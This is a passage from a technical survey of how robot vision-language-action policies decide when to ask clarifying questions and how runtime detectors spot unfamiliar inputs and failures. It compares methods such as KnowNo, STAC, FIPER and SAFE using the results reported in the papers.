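These tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, but more recent models still ask less than they should. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied a task in which a model follows instructions to place pieces, and an instruction can fit more than one piece. Working from images, GPT-5 asked a clarifying question in 16.7% of turns and the newer GPT-5.5 in only 6.2%. When they did ask, they nearly always named the piece they might confuse. *CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless someone prompts them to ask.

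Having the model reason about the ambiguity first can improve its questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) built a library of 400 past tasks. People marked the valid options for each task, and the model explained why they were valid. Given a new instruction, the planner retrieves the three most similar tasks and reasons in the same way. It then either names the valid options directly or passes its scores through conformal prediction, as KnowNo does. The researchers tested both versions with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks that emphasized safety, with a target success rate of 85% for the conformal methods.

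| Method | Right option in the set | Asked | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked needlessly in half of the clear tasks, and introspection nearly eliminated these questions. But introspection did not make confident errors any rarer, since both conformal methods made them in about 8% of all tasks. The last column gives these errors as a share of only the cases in which the robot didn't ask, which were few for KnowNo.

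The direct version did better on every measure except how often it asked, but it has no guarantee and no setting for an operator to require, say, 99% success. Someone who has to certify a robot might accept the extra questions for that reason. For a household robot that only meets familiar kinds of tasks, the direct version looks like the better choice on these numbers.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

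When a planner's prediction set contains two bowls, the instruction may be ambiguous, or glare may be hiding what one of the bowls is made of. The set doesn't show which of these is causing the uncertainty. If it's glare, the robot could just move its camera instead of asking.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses separate perception and decision scores. The perception score is a calibrated estimate of the probability that the model has identified the objects correctly. If it falls below 0.7, the robot takes another image, from a different angle or after a short wait. The decision score estimates the probability that the plan obeys a set of written rules. If it falls below 0.7, the robot doesn't carry out the plan.

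The tests involved driving, with rules such as waiting for pedestrians. Looking again raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94. After further training on plans that a formal checker had approved, the model broke a rule in 4 of 50 scenes. All four plans had decision scores below 0.7, so withholding low-scoring plans cut violations from 8% to zero. Four plans is a small sample, and rules of this kind cover only some of the possible mistakes. A plan to heat the wrong plastic bowl would break no rule, so the robot would still need to ask the user to avoid that kind of mistake.

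Neither method checks whether the arm can carry out the action the planner chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) takes its multiple-choice options from the robot's own policy. The policy generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts what the camera would show for each. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words, and the software merges descriptions that mean the same thing. The resulting descriptions become the options, along with "none of the above".

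Conformal prediction again produces a set of options, but the robot now responds in one of three ways. If the set contains one option, the robot acts on it. If it contains several, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above," the policy probably can't do the task, so the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control. The policy later learns from these corrections.

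Yuan and colleagues also deal with lucky guesses like the one about the drawer. When several outcomes fit an instruction, they calibrate on the one with the lowest score, so the set has to include all of them, and the robot asks. To keep the sets from growing too large, they have the model consider what the person might have meant:

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L}),$$

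where $\mathcal{L}$ is the instruction, $\theta$ is a possible meaning and $y$ is an option. Their example is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". If all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole, a model that only compares the options will pick that hole confidently. A model that first lists the possible meanings will include a left-handed speaker, and some of the probability shifts to "none of the above".

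A real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins or a table leg in one of two holes. An earlier method, which had a model choose among predicted outcomes without calibration, raised success on the cup task by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Calibrated questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions. People had to correct the robot during 6% of its steps on the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. But each question counted as a single step of human effort, so the 6% understates how often the robot interrupted someone.

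The calibration set had 80 cases and the test set 40, which leaves a wide margin of error around an 85% target. The guarantee also holds only if the descriptions match what would really happen. If the simulator predicts a clean grasp and the real gripper fumbles, the robot's certainty will have been based on a wrong prediction.

### Building questions into the policy

A VLA could also learn to ask by itself. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) trained a small vision-language model on 1,150 synthetic dialogues, each with an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and the resolved instruction. The model learned to output a signal marking the instruction as ambiguous or clear. If the signal is "ambiguous", the arm pauses and the model asks a question. Once the instruction is clear, the model outputs another signal to either start the movement or refuse the task, for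 instance because the object isn't there.

In 20 trials of each of 11 real tasks, such as "put the fruit on the plate" with several fruits on the table, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time. The VLA π0 succeeded 79.1% of the time when it received the clear instruction from the start, so having to ask did not lower the robot's success rate. When a much larger planner asked the questions and passed clear instructions to π0, the success rate was 78.2%, so a separate planner works about as well if the computing power is available.

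When Lin and colleagues let the language model keep learning while the robot learned to move, the model completely lost its ability to resolve ambiguity, and the robot failed every task in that comparison. They had to freeze the language model and train only the parts that produce movement. The same loss may help explain why ordinary VLAs don't ask for clarification, even though they usually start from capable vision-language models.

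The comparison provides little evidence about needless questions, because the robot's instructions were ambiguous in every trial. The system also has no adjustable cutoff, so an owner who finds that it asks too many questions would have to retrain it. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) offers a signal that could have a cutoff. Its VLA matches each instruction to objects in the scene, and the signal is how widely the model's attention spreads over the candidates. On the paper's own ambiguity benchmark, this measure separated ambiguous instructions from clear ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.81.

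### When the token probabilities are hidden

KnowNo needs the probability that a model assigns to each letter, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities. This already limits which models researchers can use. For example, Yuan and colleagues used a Gemini 3 model to describe the outcomes but chose among them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model whose interface exposes the token probabilities they wanted for comparison.

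One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calculates that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples, which is too many for a robot to wait for. But conformal prediction only needs the options in the right order of plausibility, and about 30 samples give a rough order. Many options tie with so few samples, so the method also measures how much the answers to a question vary overall and how close in meaning each answer is to the most common one. On general-knowledge questions, it mostly produced smaller prediction sets than methods with access to the probabilities.

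However, if the model never gives the right answer in 30 samples, that answer gets no score. Ren and colleagues had the same problem with a similar approach. In some scenes the model missed the right option under all 20 versions of the prompt, and beyond a certain point more human help no longer raised the success rate.

Having the model state its uncertainty as a number takes less computation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate each request from 0 (the goal allows exactly one correct solution) to 1 (critical details are missing). A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't mention. The agent must ask if the rating is above a set threshold. Such ratings can be badly off. When Yuan and colleagues had their model report its own probabilities, they were poorly calibrated. When the model reasoned step by step first,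 it often judged instructions to be ambiguous, and the robot asked nearly every time.

Conformal prediction can use any of these numbers as a score, and its guarantee still holds. But if clear and unclear instructions get similar scores, no cutoff will separate them, and the robot will ask about nearly all of them or nearly none, as happened on *AmbiK*.

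## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Even with a clear instruction, a robot may face a scene unlike anything in its training data, such as one with a glass bowl when every bowl in the demonstrations was opaque. Several methods measure how unfamiliar a scene is, and this measurement can serve as a failure score. These methods need examples of familiar situations but no recorded failures.

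Most of these methods compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a policy computes from its observations and uses to choose a movement. They use embeddings rather than raw camera images because a change of lighting alters every pixel in an image.

### Distance to familiar examples

The simplest score is the distance from the current embedding to the average one in the training data. Plain distance ignores how much each number normally varies. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

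$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary, alone and together.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Both average zero and they vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 4. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the average in plain distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances differ:

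$$\frac{4^2}{1}+\frac{0^2}{4}=16, \qquad \frac{0^2}{1}+\frac{4^2}{4}=4.$$

The first point is four standard deviations out and the second only two, so the first is far more unusual.

*VLA-FAIL* applies this formula just before a VLA's output layer. It computes one distance for each movement in the action chunk and uses the largest as its score. Many VLAs generate movements from random noise, so the detector always starts from the same noise sample so that the score doesn't vary by chance. Preparing it for π0.5 took about an hour on one task and required the data used to fine-tune the policy. At run time, it adds 1% to 2% to the policy's computing time.

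A single average and covariance treat the embeddings as one cluster. If half the demonstrations approach a bowl from the left and half from the right, the average lies between the two groups, and an unfamiliar embedding there would get a low score. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest stored example, but they must store and search the examples. PCA-kmeans is a compromise that compresses the embeddings, sorts them into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. When failed runs are available, these scores can also use them. In Park and colleagues' versions, the score is high when an embedding is far from successful runs and close to failed ones.

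Any score computed from embeddings can miss information the policy has discarded. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 specific and vague wordings of ten tasks. Uncertainty scores that used only the features feeding the last layer barely changed with the wording. When the researchers added embeddings from earlier in the model, all but one of the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer.

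### Networks that work only on familiar inputs

An *autoencoder* compresses an input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. If it has trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score:

$$r(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ compresses and $D$ rebuilds. Each check takes one pass through both parts. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this error to find anomalies in mobile robots with arms. With images, the error adds up over pixels, so a patterned tablecloth may raise it more than a small metal bowl would. An autoencoder that compresses too little may also rebuild objects it has never seen.

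*Random network distillation* (RND) uses two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on familiar inputs. It has had no practice elsewhere, so the gap between them should grow on unfamiliar inputs:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(x) = \lVert f_\theta(x) - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

Both networks can be small, so the check takes little computation, but how well it works depends on their design. If the second network generalises too well, it will also match the first on unfamiliar inputs, and the check will miss those inputs.

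A third option is to estimate how probable an observation is among familiar ones. Xu and colleagues' version, logpZO, uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. Here the network learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. In training, it receives a point partway between an observation $O$ and a noise sample $Z$,

$$O[s] = O + s\,(Z-O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

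and learns to output the direction $Z-O$. At run time, one step from a new observation gives a noise estimate, and its squared length is the score:

$$\hat Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad s_{\text{logpZO}} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2.$$

Familiar observations should land where Gaussian noise usually lies, and unfamiliar ones farther out. Using this distance avoids computing an exact probability, which would require an integral that is hard to estimate for large inputs, such as the 4,176-number observations in one of the real tasks. However, the training does not guarantee that an unfamiliar observation will land far out.

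### How well FAIL-Detect works

Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with eight other scores in FAIL-Detect, their system that learns to detect failures using only data from successful runs. FAIL-Detect's alarm threshold changes during a run.

The four simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can to a bin, assembling a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. A physical two-armed robot did the towel-folding and spill-cleaning tasks described earlier. Each task had a familiar version and a changed one. The simulated tests used up to 2,000 runs per setting, and the hardware tests at most 50.

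With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in deployment, where users have to choose the score beforehand. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on hardware. RND did so in 10 and 8, and PCA-kmeans in 3 and 7.

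The main competitor was STAC, which samples 256 possible action chunks at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. It ranked in the top three in 9 of the 16 simulated comparisons. But it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for logpZO, and was too slow to test on the real robot. Its alarms usually came after an average successful run would have finished.

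logpZO's alarms often coincided with a visible mistake: the nut slipped from the gripper, both arms dropped the hammer, or a fold failed. This suggests that the score responds to real trouble, but an alarm when the hammer drops is too late to save the hammer. The learned scores also sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera images.

Later comparisons show no clear winner among the formulas. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) retested several scores on five other tasks. Average balanced accuracy was 69% for logpZO, 67% for their version of RND and 61% for PCA-kmeans. In *VLA-FAIL*, neither RND nor logpZO did better on average than the Mahalanobis distance on the same features. Because it also needs no extra network, the Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first choice for a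 VLA.

### Disagreement between policies

*Ensemble* methods train several policies on the same data from different random starting points. The policies should agree where the data are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where the data are sparse, so their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare policies that use flow matching to turn noise into an action chunk. At each of $N$ steps, a policy computes a velocity, the direction in which to move the unfinished chunk. For two policies with velocities $v^1$ and $v^2$, the disagreement along one path is

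$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\bigl\lVert v^1(x_\ell) - v^2(x_\ell) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the unfinished chunk and $s_\ell$ rises from 0 towards 1, so later steps count more. The method averages this over several noise samples and over the paths of both policies. Its failure detection was 8 percentage points more accurate overall than that of the existing methods they compared.

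Comparing policies requires training, storing and running at least one more policy. Policies that learned from the same demonstrations can also make the same mistake and output the same wrong movement.

A cheaper approach keeps one policy and estimates how far its last-layer weights could shift and still fit the training data. It then works out how much the movements would vary. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found an error in an earlier method of this kind, BayesDiff. Suppose the policy takes $T$ steps, each contributing an error of variance $\sigma^2/T^2$. If the errors are independent, as BayesDiff in effect assumes, the total variance is

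$$T \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T},$$

which shrinks towards zero as the steps get finer. But the same uncertain weights act at every step, so the errors push in the same direction and the total stays near $\sigma^2$. In simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance it should have found, while the corrected method came within 0.2%.

The better of the two corrected versions classified 79% of runs correctly on nine simulated household tasks, more than any other single-policy method tested. But it took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5, and even the fastest method took half a second. On an arm as fast as Podolinsky and colleagues', a check this slow would cover only some of the action chunks.

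### Measuring coverage with one policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, ask whether a single policy's embeddings can replace an ensemble. Their October 2026 method adds a small "head" to a trained VLA without changing its movements. The head first measures the similarity of two embeddings,

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

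which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart; $\ell$ sets how quickly. It then computes how much uncertainty remains after taking all the training examples $Z$ into account:

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z).$$

Here $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities between training examples, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one training example and a negligible $\lambda$, the formula reduces to $1-k^2$. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

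The researchers tested two heads on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in simulation. One head takes its input from the vision-language part of the model, and the other from the part that generates movement. The researchers compared both heads with the two-policy disagreement score described above.

| | Vision-language head | Movement head | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with task failure | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
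| Value for choosing when to hand over | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Minutes to score 500 starting scenes | 0.8 | 8.9 | 38.8 |

For the second row, a stronger policy stood in for a human helper and took over the starting scenes with the highest scores. A value of 0 means this choice of scenes was no better than random, and 1 means it was perfect in hindsight. The heads thus matched the ensemble with much less computation. They also helped select which demonstrations to request. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded 65.7% of the time when the vision-language head was used to select them, and 54.7% when they were selected at random.

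Much of this success, though, came from separating well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones, which is easy. Just counting the demonstrations of each task gave a correlation of 0.82 and a handover value of 0.52. The scores were little help in identifying the difficult starts within a task, where the best handover value was 0.11.

Keller and colleagues therefore also tested deliberate changes such as dimmed lights, reworded instructions and moved objects. Across 17 changes, the movement head separated altered starting scenes from unaltered ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the ensemble. Its handover value within tasks rose to 0.46, against 0.40. The stronger policy had trained on the kinds of changes used in the handover test, so a helper without that training might add less.

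Extra heads can also show which input is unfamiliar. When the wrist camera went black, the head for that camera detected it perfectly, while the heads for the other raw inputs did no better than chance. A robot with such heads could ask someone to check the wrist camera instead of asking for help in general terms. Extra heads also detect some problems that the vision-language head misses. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm, the vision-language head did not detect the error, but a head that read only the robot's state always did.

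### A fast check and a slow judgement

A fast anomaly score can indicate that something is new but not whether it is dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses such a score to decide when a slower language model should assess the scene. Its example is a delivery drone approaching its landing site.

An object detector first turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model converts that into an embedding $e_t$. The anomaly score compares it with the embeddings $e_i$ of earlier, safe flights:

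$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is low if the drone has seen something similar before. In text-based tests, the threshold let 95% of the familiar observations pass. The check ran 20 times a second on the onboard computer.

When the score crosses the threshold, a large language model receives the scene description and chooses between continuing and a fallback, such as landing in a field. In simulated air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it called for a fallback in 65% of the dangerous ones.

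The drone keeps flying while the model works, so a safe landing site may be out of reach by the time the answer arrives. The flight controller plans a route to every fallback in advance and, after an anomaly, follows a path that keeps them all available. This usually slows the drone. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback the model chose. It did so in only 23% of scenarios with a controller that planned fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after the danger was clear.

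The 100% figure is for reaching the chosen site, not for choosing the right one, and it assumes that the answer arrives within 1.5 seconds. In the hardware timings, GPT-4 queries with reasoning averaged 18.9 seconds, and an older, weaker model took 3.1 seconds. A robot arm above a kitchen counter has an easier problem because it can often stop and wait.

### When the robot can handle something new

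The main objection to all these scores is that a robot can often handle something new, as the purple bowl example illustrated. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues conclude that, for modern generalist policies, a change in the input is not by itself a reliable sign of failure. In the five tasks of the 2025 study, PCA-kmeans raised an alarm in 76% of the successful runs. Keller and colleagues found that mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score without reducing success. Among the changes that their movement head detected almost perfectly, some reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail completely.

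One response is to require a second sign of trouble. Römer and colleagues' 2025 system, FIPER, adds up its RND score over recent steps, so one odd image has little effect. It raises an alarm only if this total is high and the policy's proposed movements are also unusually uncertain. The researchers compared this with a rule that raises an alarm when either sign appears, using two kinds of threshold.

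| Alarm when | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | stricter | 72% | 16% |
| Either score is high | stricter | 98% | 82% |
| Both scores are high | more sensitive | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | more sensitive | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both signs removes most false alarms but misses more failures. Even at the 16% rate, the robot would make about 11 needless requests for help in the 70 bowl runs that would have succeeded. The researchers suggest raising an alarm on either sign where a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive. They tested only policies trained for a single task, so a generalist robot's false-alarm rate could differ.

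Another approach is to ignore changes that don't affect performance. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues train a policy with a guaranteed level of performance in familiar environments. If the robot does worse than that in a new place, this is evidence that the place differs in a way that matters. The method limits both false alarms and missed changes, and it needs only a handful of trials. But the robot has to perform poorly in those trials for the method to detect a change, so it is better suited to checking a new site than to stopping a household robot from dropping a bowl.

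A third possibility is to look for stalled progress. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to estimate how far the task has advanced, and this estimate stops rising when the robot enters unfamiliar conditions. The method, trained only on familiar runs, separated disturbed runs from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on one group of tasks and 0.85 on another. A robot that copes with an unfamiliar object, such as a purple bowl, should keep making progress and so raise no alarm. However, the test's labels recorded whether a run was disturbed, not whether the robot failed.

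### Failure in a familiar scene

The opposite error is a low score during a run that fails. In Xu and colleagues' frame-assembly task, the policy failed in 23% of 1,000 simulated runs even though the scene had not changed. Some of these failures create an unfamiliar scene that a detector can respond to, such as a part on the floor, but others never look unusual. *VLA-FAIL* can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and movements stay consistent. If both bowls appeared in the training data, reaching for the metal one may look as familiar as reaching for the plastic one.

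A low score shows that the training data include something similar, but the policy may not have learned to handle it. Success also depends partly on chance. When Keller and colleagues ran a partly trained policy several times from identical starting scenes, differences between those repeats accounted for 44% of the variation in success. No score computed from the starting scene can predict that variation.

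## Detecting failure from the robot's planned actions and internal state

Each time a policy plans, it produces proposed movements, sometimes with probabilities, and the activations that led to them. A detector can check these for signs of failure. They change during a run even when the scene looks ordinary, so they may show a problem when a familiar task goes wrong but a score based on what the robot sees stays low.

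### Token probabilities

Some VLAs output their movements as tokens, and the probabilities of those tokens can be used to detect failure without extra computation. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per movement, for position, rotation and the gripper, and picks the most probable token each time. *SAFE* tests four scores based on either the chosen tokens' probabilities or how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. On simulated tasks that were new to the detector, the scores' average ROC-AUCs across two VLAs ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. On a real arm, none exceeded 0.54.

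Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the average probability a VLA assigns to its chosen tokens matches its chance of success. They ran four VLAs on four suites of simulated tasks, 500 runs per combination, and recorded this average as the model's confidence before the robot moved. They sorted the runs into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. OpenVLA's was 0.06 on a suite where it succeeded 88% of the time, but 0.38 on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded 53% of the time.

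Even a small error doesn't make the confidence useful as an alarm. A robot that always reports 0.88 and succeeds 88% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score never distinguishes a bad run from a good one. The Brier score is a stricter test. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. On one suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of runs and its confidence had a Brier score of 0.150. Always reporting 0.828 would have given

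$$0.828 \times (1-0.828) = 0.142,$$

which is better. The same holds for all 22 combinations of model and task suite that Zollo and Zemel tested, including compressed versions of OpenVLA. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand, but it shows how little the raw confidence added.

Zollo and Zemel cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to 40% by averaging its confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, though this improved the Brier score in the example above only from 0.150 to 0.145. They also rescaled the confidence separately for each part of the movement, since the gripper's tokens can be well calibrated while the wrist's are not. In some cases, this cut the error by almost 20% compared with rescaling everything together.

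The policy's confidence best distinguished successful runs from failed ones about halfway through a run. Towards the end, the two looked more alike again. Zollo and Zemel point out that a policy may be confident about its next movement even when the task can no longer succeed. For example, after the robot drops the bowl, the policy may still have high confidence in moving the empty gripper to the microwave.

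### The spread of repeated samples

VLAs such as π0 generate movements from random noise and have no token probabilities. A detector can instead sample several action chunks from the same observation and measure how much they differ. In *SAFE*, the variance of ten samples had an average ROC-AUC of 0.71 on new tasks. But drawing ten samples took π0 1.5 times as long as drawing one, and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

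Measuring uncertainty by variance also makes a choice between two good plans look like uncertainty. Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and the bowl. A sound policy might pass 4 cm to the left of the glass in half of its samples and 4 cm to the right in the other half. A confused policy might spread its samples evenly over eight positions, from 3.5 cm left to 3.5 cm right, and often hit the glass. The sound policy has a variance of 16 cm², while the confused one has a variance of only 5.25 cm².

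*Entropy* ranks them correctly. It depends on how many positions the samples are spread over, regardless of how far apart those positions are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples at position $i$. The sound policy has an entropy of 1 bit and the confused one has 3 bits. FIPER, the 2025 system by Römer and colleagues that raises an alarm only when two signs of trouble coincide, uses entropy for one of them. It divides each coordinate of the gripper's planned position into bins, computes the entropy for each future step, and adds up the results over the chunk.

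### Comparing each plan with the previous one

Another approach is to check whether the policy's consecutive plans agree. The unexecuted part of one action chunk covers the same moments as the start of the next, so the two should roughly match if the run is going as planned.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a failure score called STAC, for "statistical temporal action consistency". In a simplified version, the policy plans four gripper positions at a time, in centimetres along the counter, and the robot carries out the first two. The first chunk is 10, 12, 14, 16, so 14 and 16 go unused.

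| New chunk | Unused part of the old chunk | New plan for the same moments | Average difference | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 17, 19, 21 | 14, 16 | 14, 17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18, 21, 23, 24 | 19, 21 | 18, 21 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 19, 16, 13, 10 | 23, 24 | 19, 16 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 17, 22, 25, 27 | 13, 10 | 17, 22 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

Suppose 95% of past successful runs ended with a sum below 5. If the threshold is set at 5, the alarm sounds at the third new chunk, when the policy abruptly reverses direction.

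The real method compares batches of 32 or 256 sampled plans, because two single samples may differ just by passing the glass on different sides. One of its distance measures is

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sim}(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sim}(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sim}(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are samples of the old plan, $b$ and $b'$ are samples of the new one, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both batches are split between left and right in the same proportions, the distance is about zero. STAC adds up these distances over the run:

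$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat D_i,$$

where $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned by time $t$.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on policies trained for single tasks. In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box with three lids, and some of the boxes had unfamiliar proportions. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. Methods that measured the novelty of the scene flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box as a failure.

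### When the robot is steadily wrong

STAC checks whether the policy's plans agree with each other, not whether they fit the instruction. A robot reaching smoothly for the metal bowl would add about 0.5 to the sum at each step, the same as if it were reaching for the plastic one. The same is true of a robot that stands still and keeps planning to stand still. When Agia and colleagues changed the scenes so that the policies mostly failed in this steady way, STAC detected only 44% of the failures.

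Sentinel therefore combines this detector with a VLM and raises an alarm if either one does. The VLM receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes its own questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answers them, and decides whether the robot can still finish in time. It needs video for this. When GPT-4o was given only a single image, it judged every run in the box task to be a failure.

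Across the simulated and real tasks, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures, and 18% more than either detector alone. In the scenes with mostly steady failures, it detected 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In a small hardware test, a mobile robot pushed a chair up to a table in 20 runs, half of which failed. STAC detected eight of the ten failures, GPT-4o detected nine, and together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

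The VLM, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the researchers queried it only twice per run. In the box task, which had a 24-second limit, its alarms came after about 21 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable because steady failures rarely need urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a robot that has frozen, but less so for one that is putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Newer models may answer faster, but a VLM that judges progress still can't detect a failure until the robot has had time to make some progress.

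### How STAC did in later tests

Adding up differences over a whole run can set off an alarm just because the run is long. In the table above, a run with an ordinary difference of 0.5 at each step would cross the threshold of 5 at the 11th new chunk. Römer and colleagues found that summed scores did much better on tasks where failed runs last much longer than successful ones. They conclude that such scores detect failures mainly by how long the run lasts, which makes the alarms late.

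FIPER, which adds up its scores over recent steps only, had an average balanced accuracy of 78% across five tasks, compared with 74% for its entropy score alone and 68% for STAC. On average, FIPER detected failures after 30% of the maximum run length, and STAC after 42%. The researchers chose each method's settings based on its results on these same tasks, so these figures probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

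One of the five tasks was pushing a T-shaped block into position. STAC's balanced accuracy on this task was over 90% in Agia and colleagues' tests but only 71% in Römer and colleagues' later test, although both used the same variations of the block. Römer and colleagues also gave STAC a limited window, which may explain some of the drop.

STAC's results on VLAs depend heavily on how the policy fails. In *SAFE*, a version of STAC with ten samples reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85 for π0-FAST on new tasks but 0.48 for π0, which is no better than chance. π0-FAST tends to fail with unstable movements, which STAC is designed to detect. π0 may fail more steadily, for example by repeating a missed grasp and following its plan closely each time. STAC can't monitor OpenVLA because OpenVLA predicts one movement at a time, so its plans never overlap.

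A cheaper comparison uses only the plans that the policy generates anyway. *VLA-FAIL* takes the average difference between the overlapping parts of two chunks and divides it by the distance the plan covers, because a disagreement of 2 cm matters more in a careful grasp than in a wide swing. It then smooths the result:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t,$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the latest scaled difference. A constant difference of 0.5 gives a score that levels off at 0.5, so a long run doesn't trigger an alarm just by being long.

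*VLA-FAIL* combines this score with the Mahalanobis distance described in the previous section and raises an alarm when either crosses its threshold. Its tests covered six real tasks and two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with about 80 runs for each combination. Results were measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where *precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, *recall* is the detection rate, and a perfect score is 1. Over the 12 combinations, plan comparison alone averages 0.89, the two scores together 0.86, the distance alone 0.82, and STAC with 32 samples 0.63. Adding the distance score slightly lowers the average but often gives earlier alarms.

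The researchers suggest that one sample did better than 32 because STAC also counts disagreements among plans the robot never carries out, which causes false alarms when the policy is choosing between two good options. In simulation, the ranking depended on the policy. STAC was almost perfect for X-VLA, though slower to raise the alarm. For π0.5, it scored only 0.45, while the single-sample comparison scored 0.75.

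### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* trains a network with one or two layers on the VLA's *features*, the activations just before the model turns them into movements. The network learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks and outputs a failure score. It trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

There are two versions. One judges each moment separately and adds up the results:

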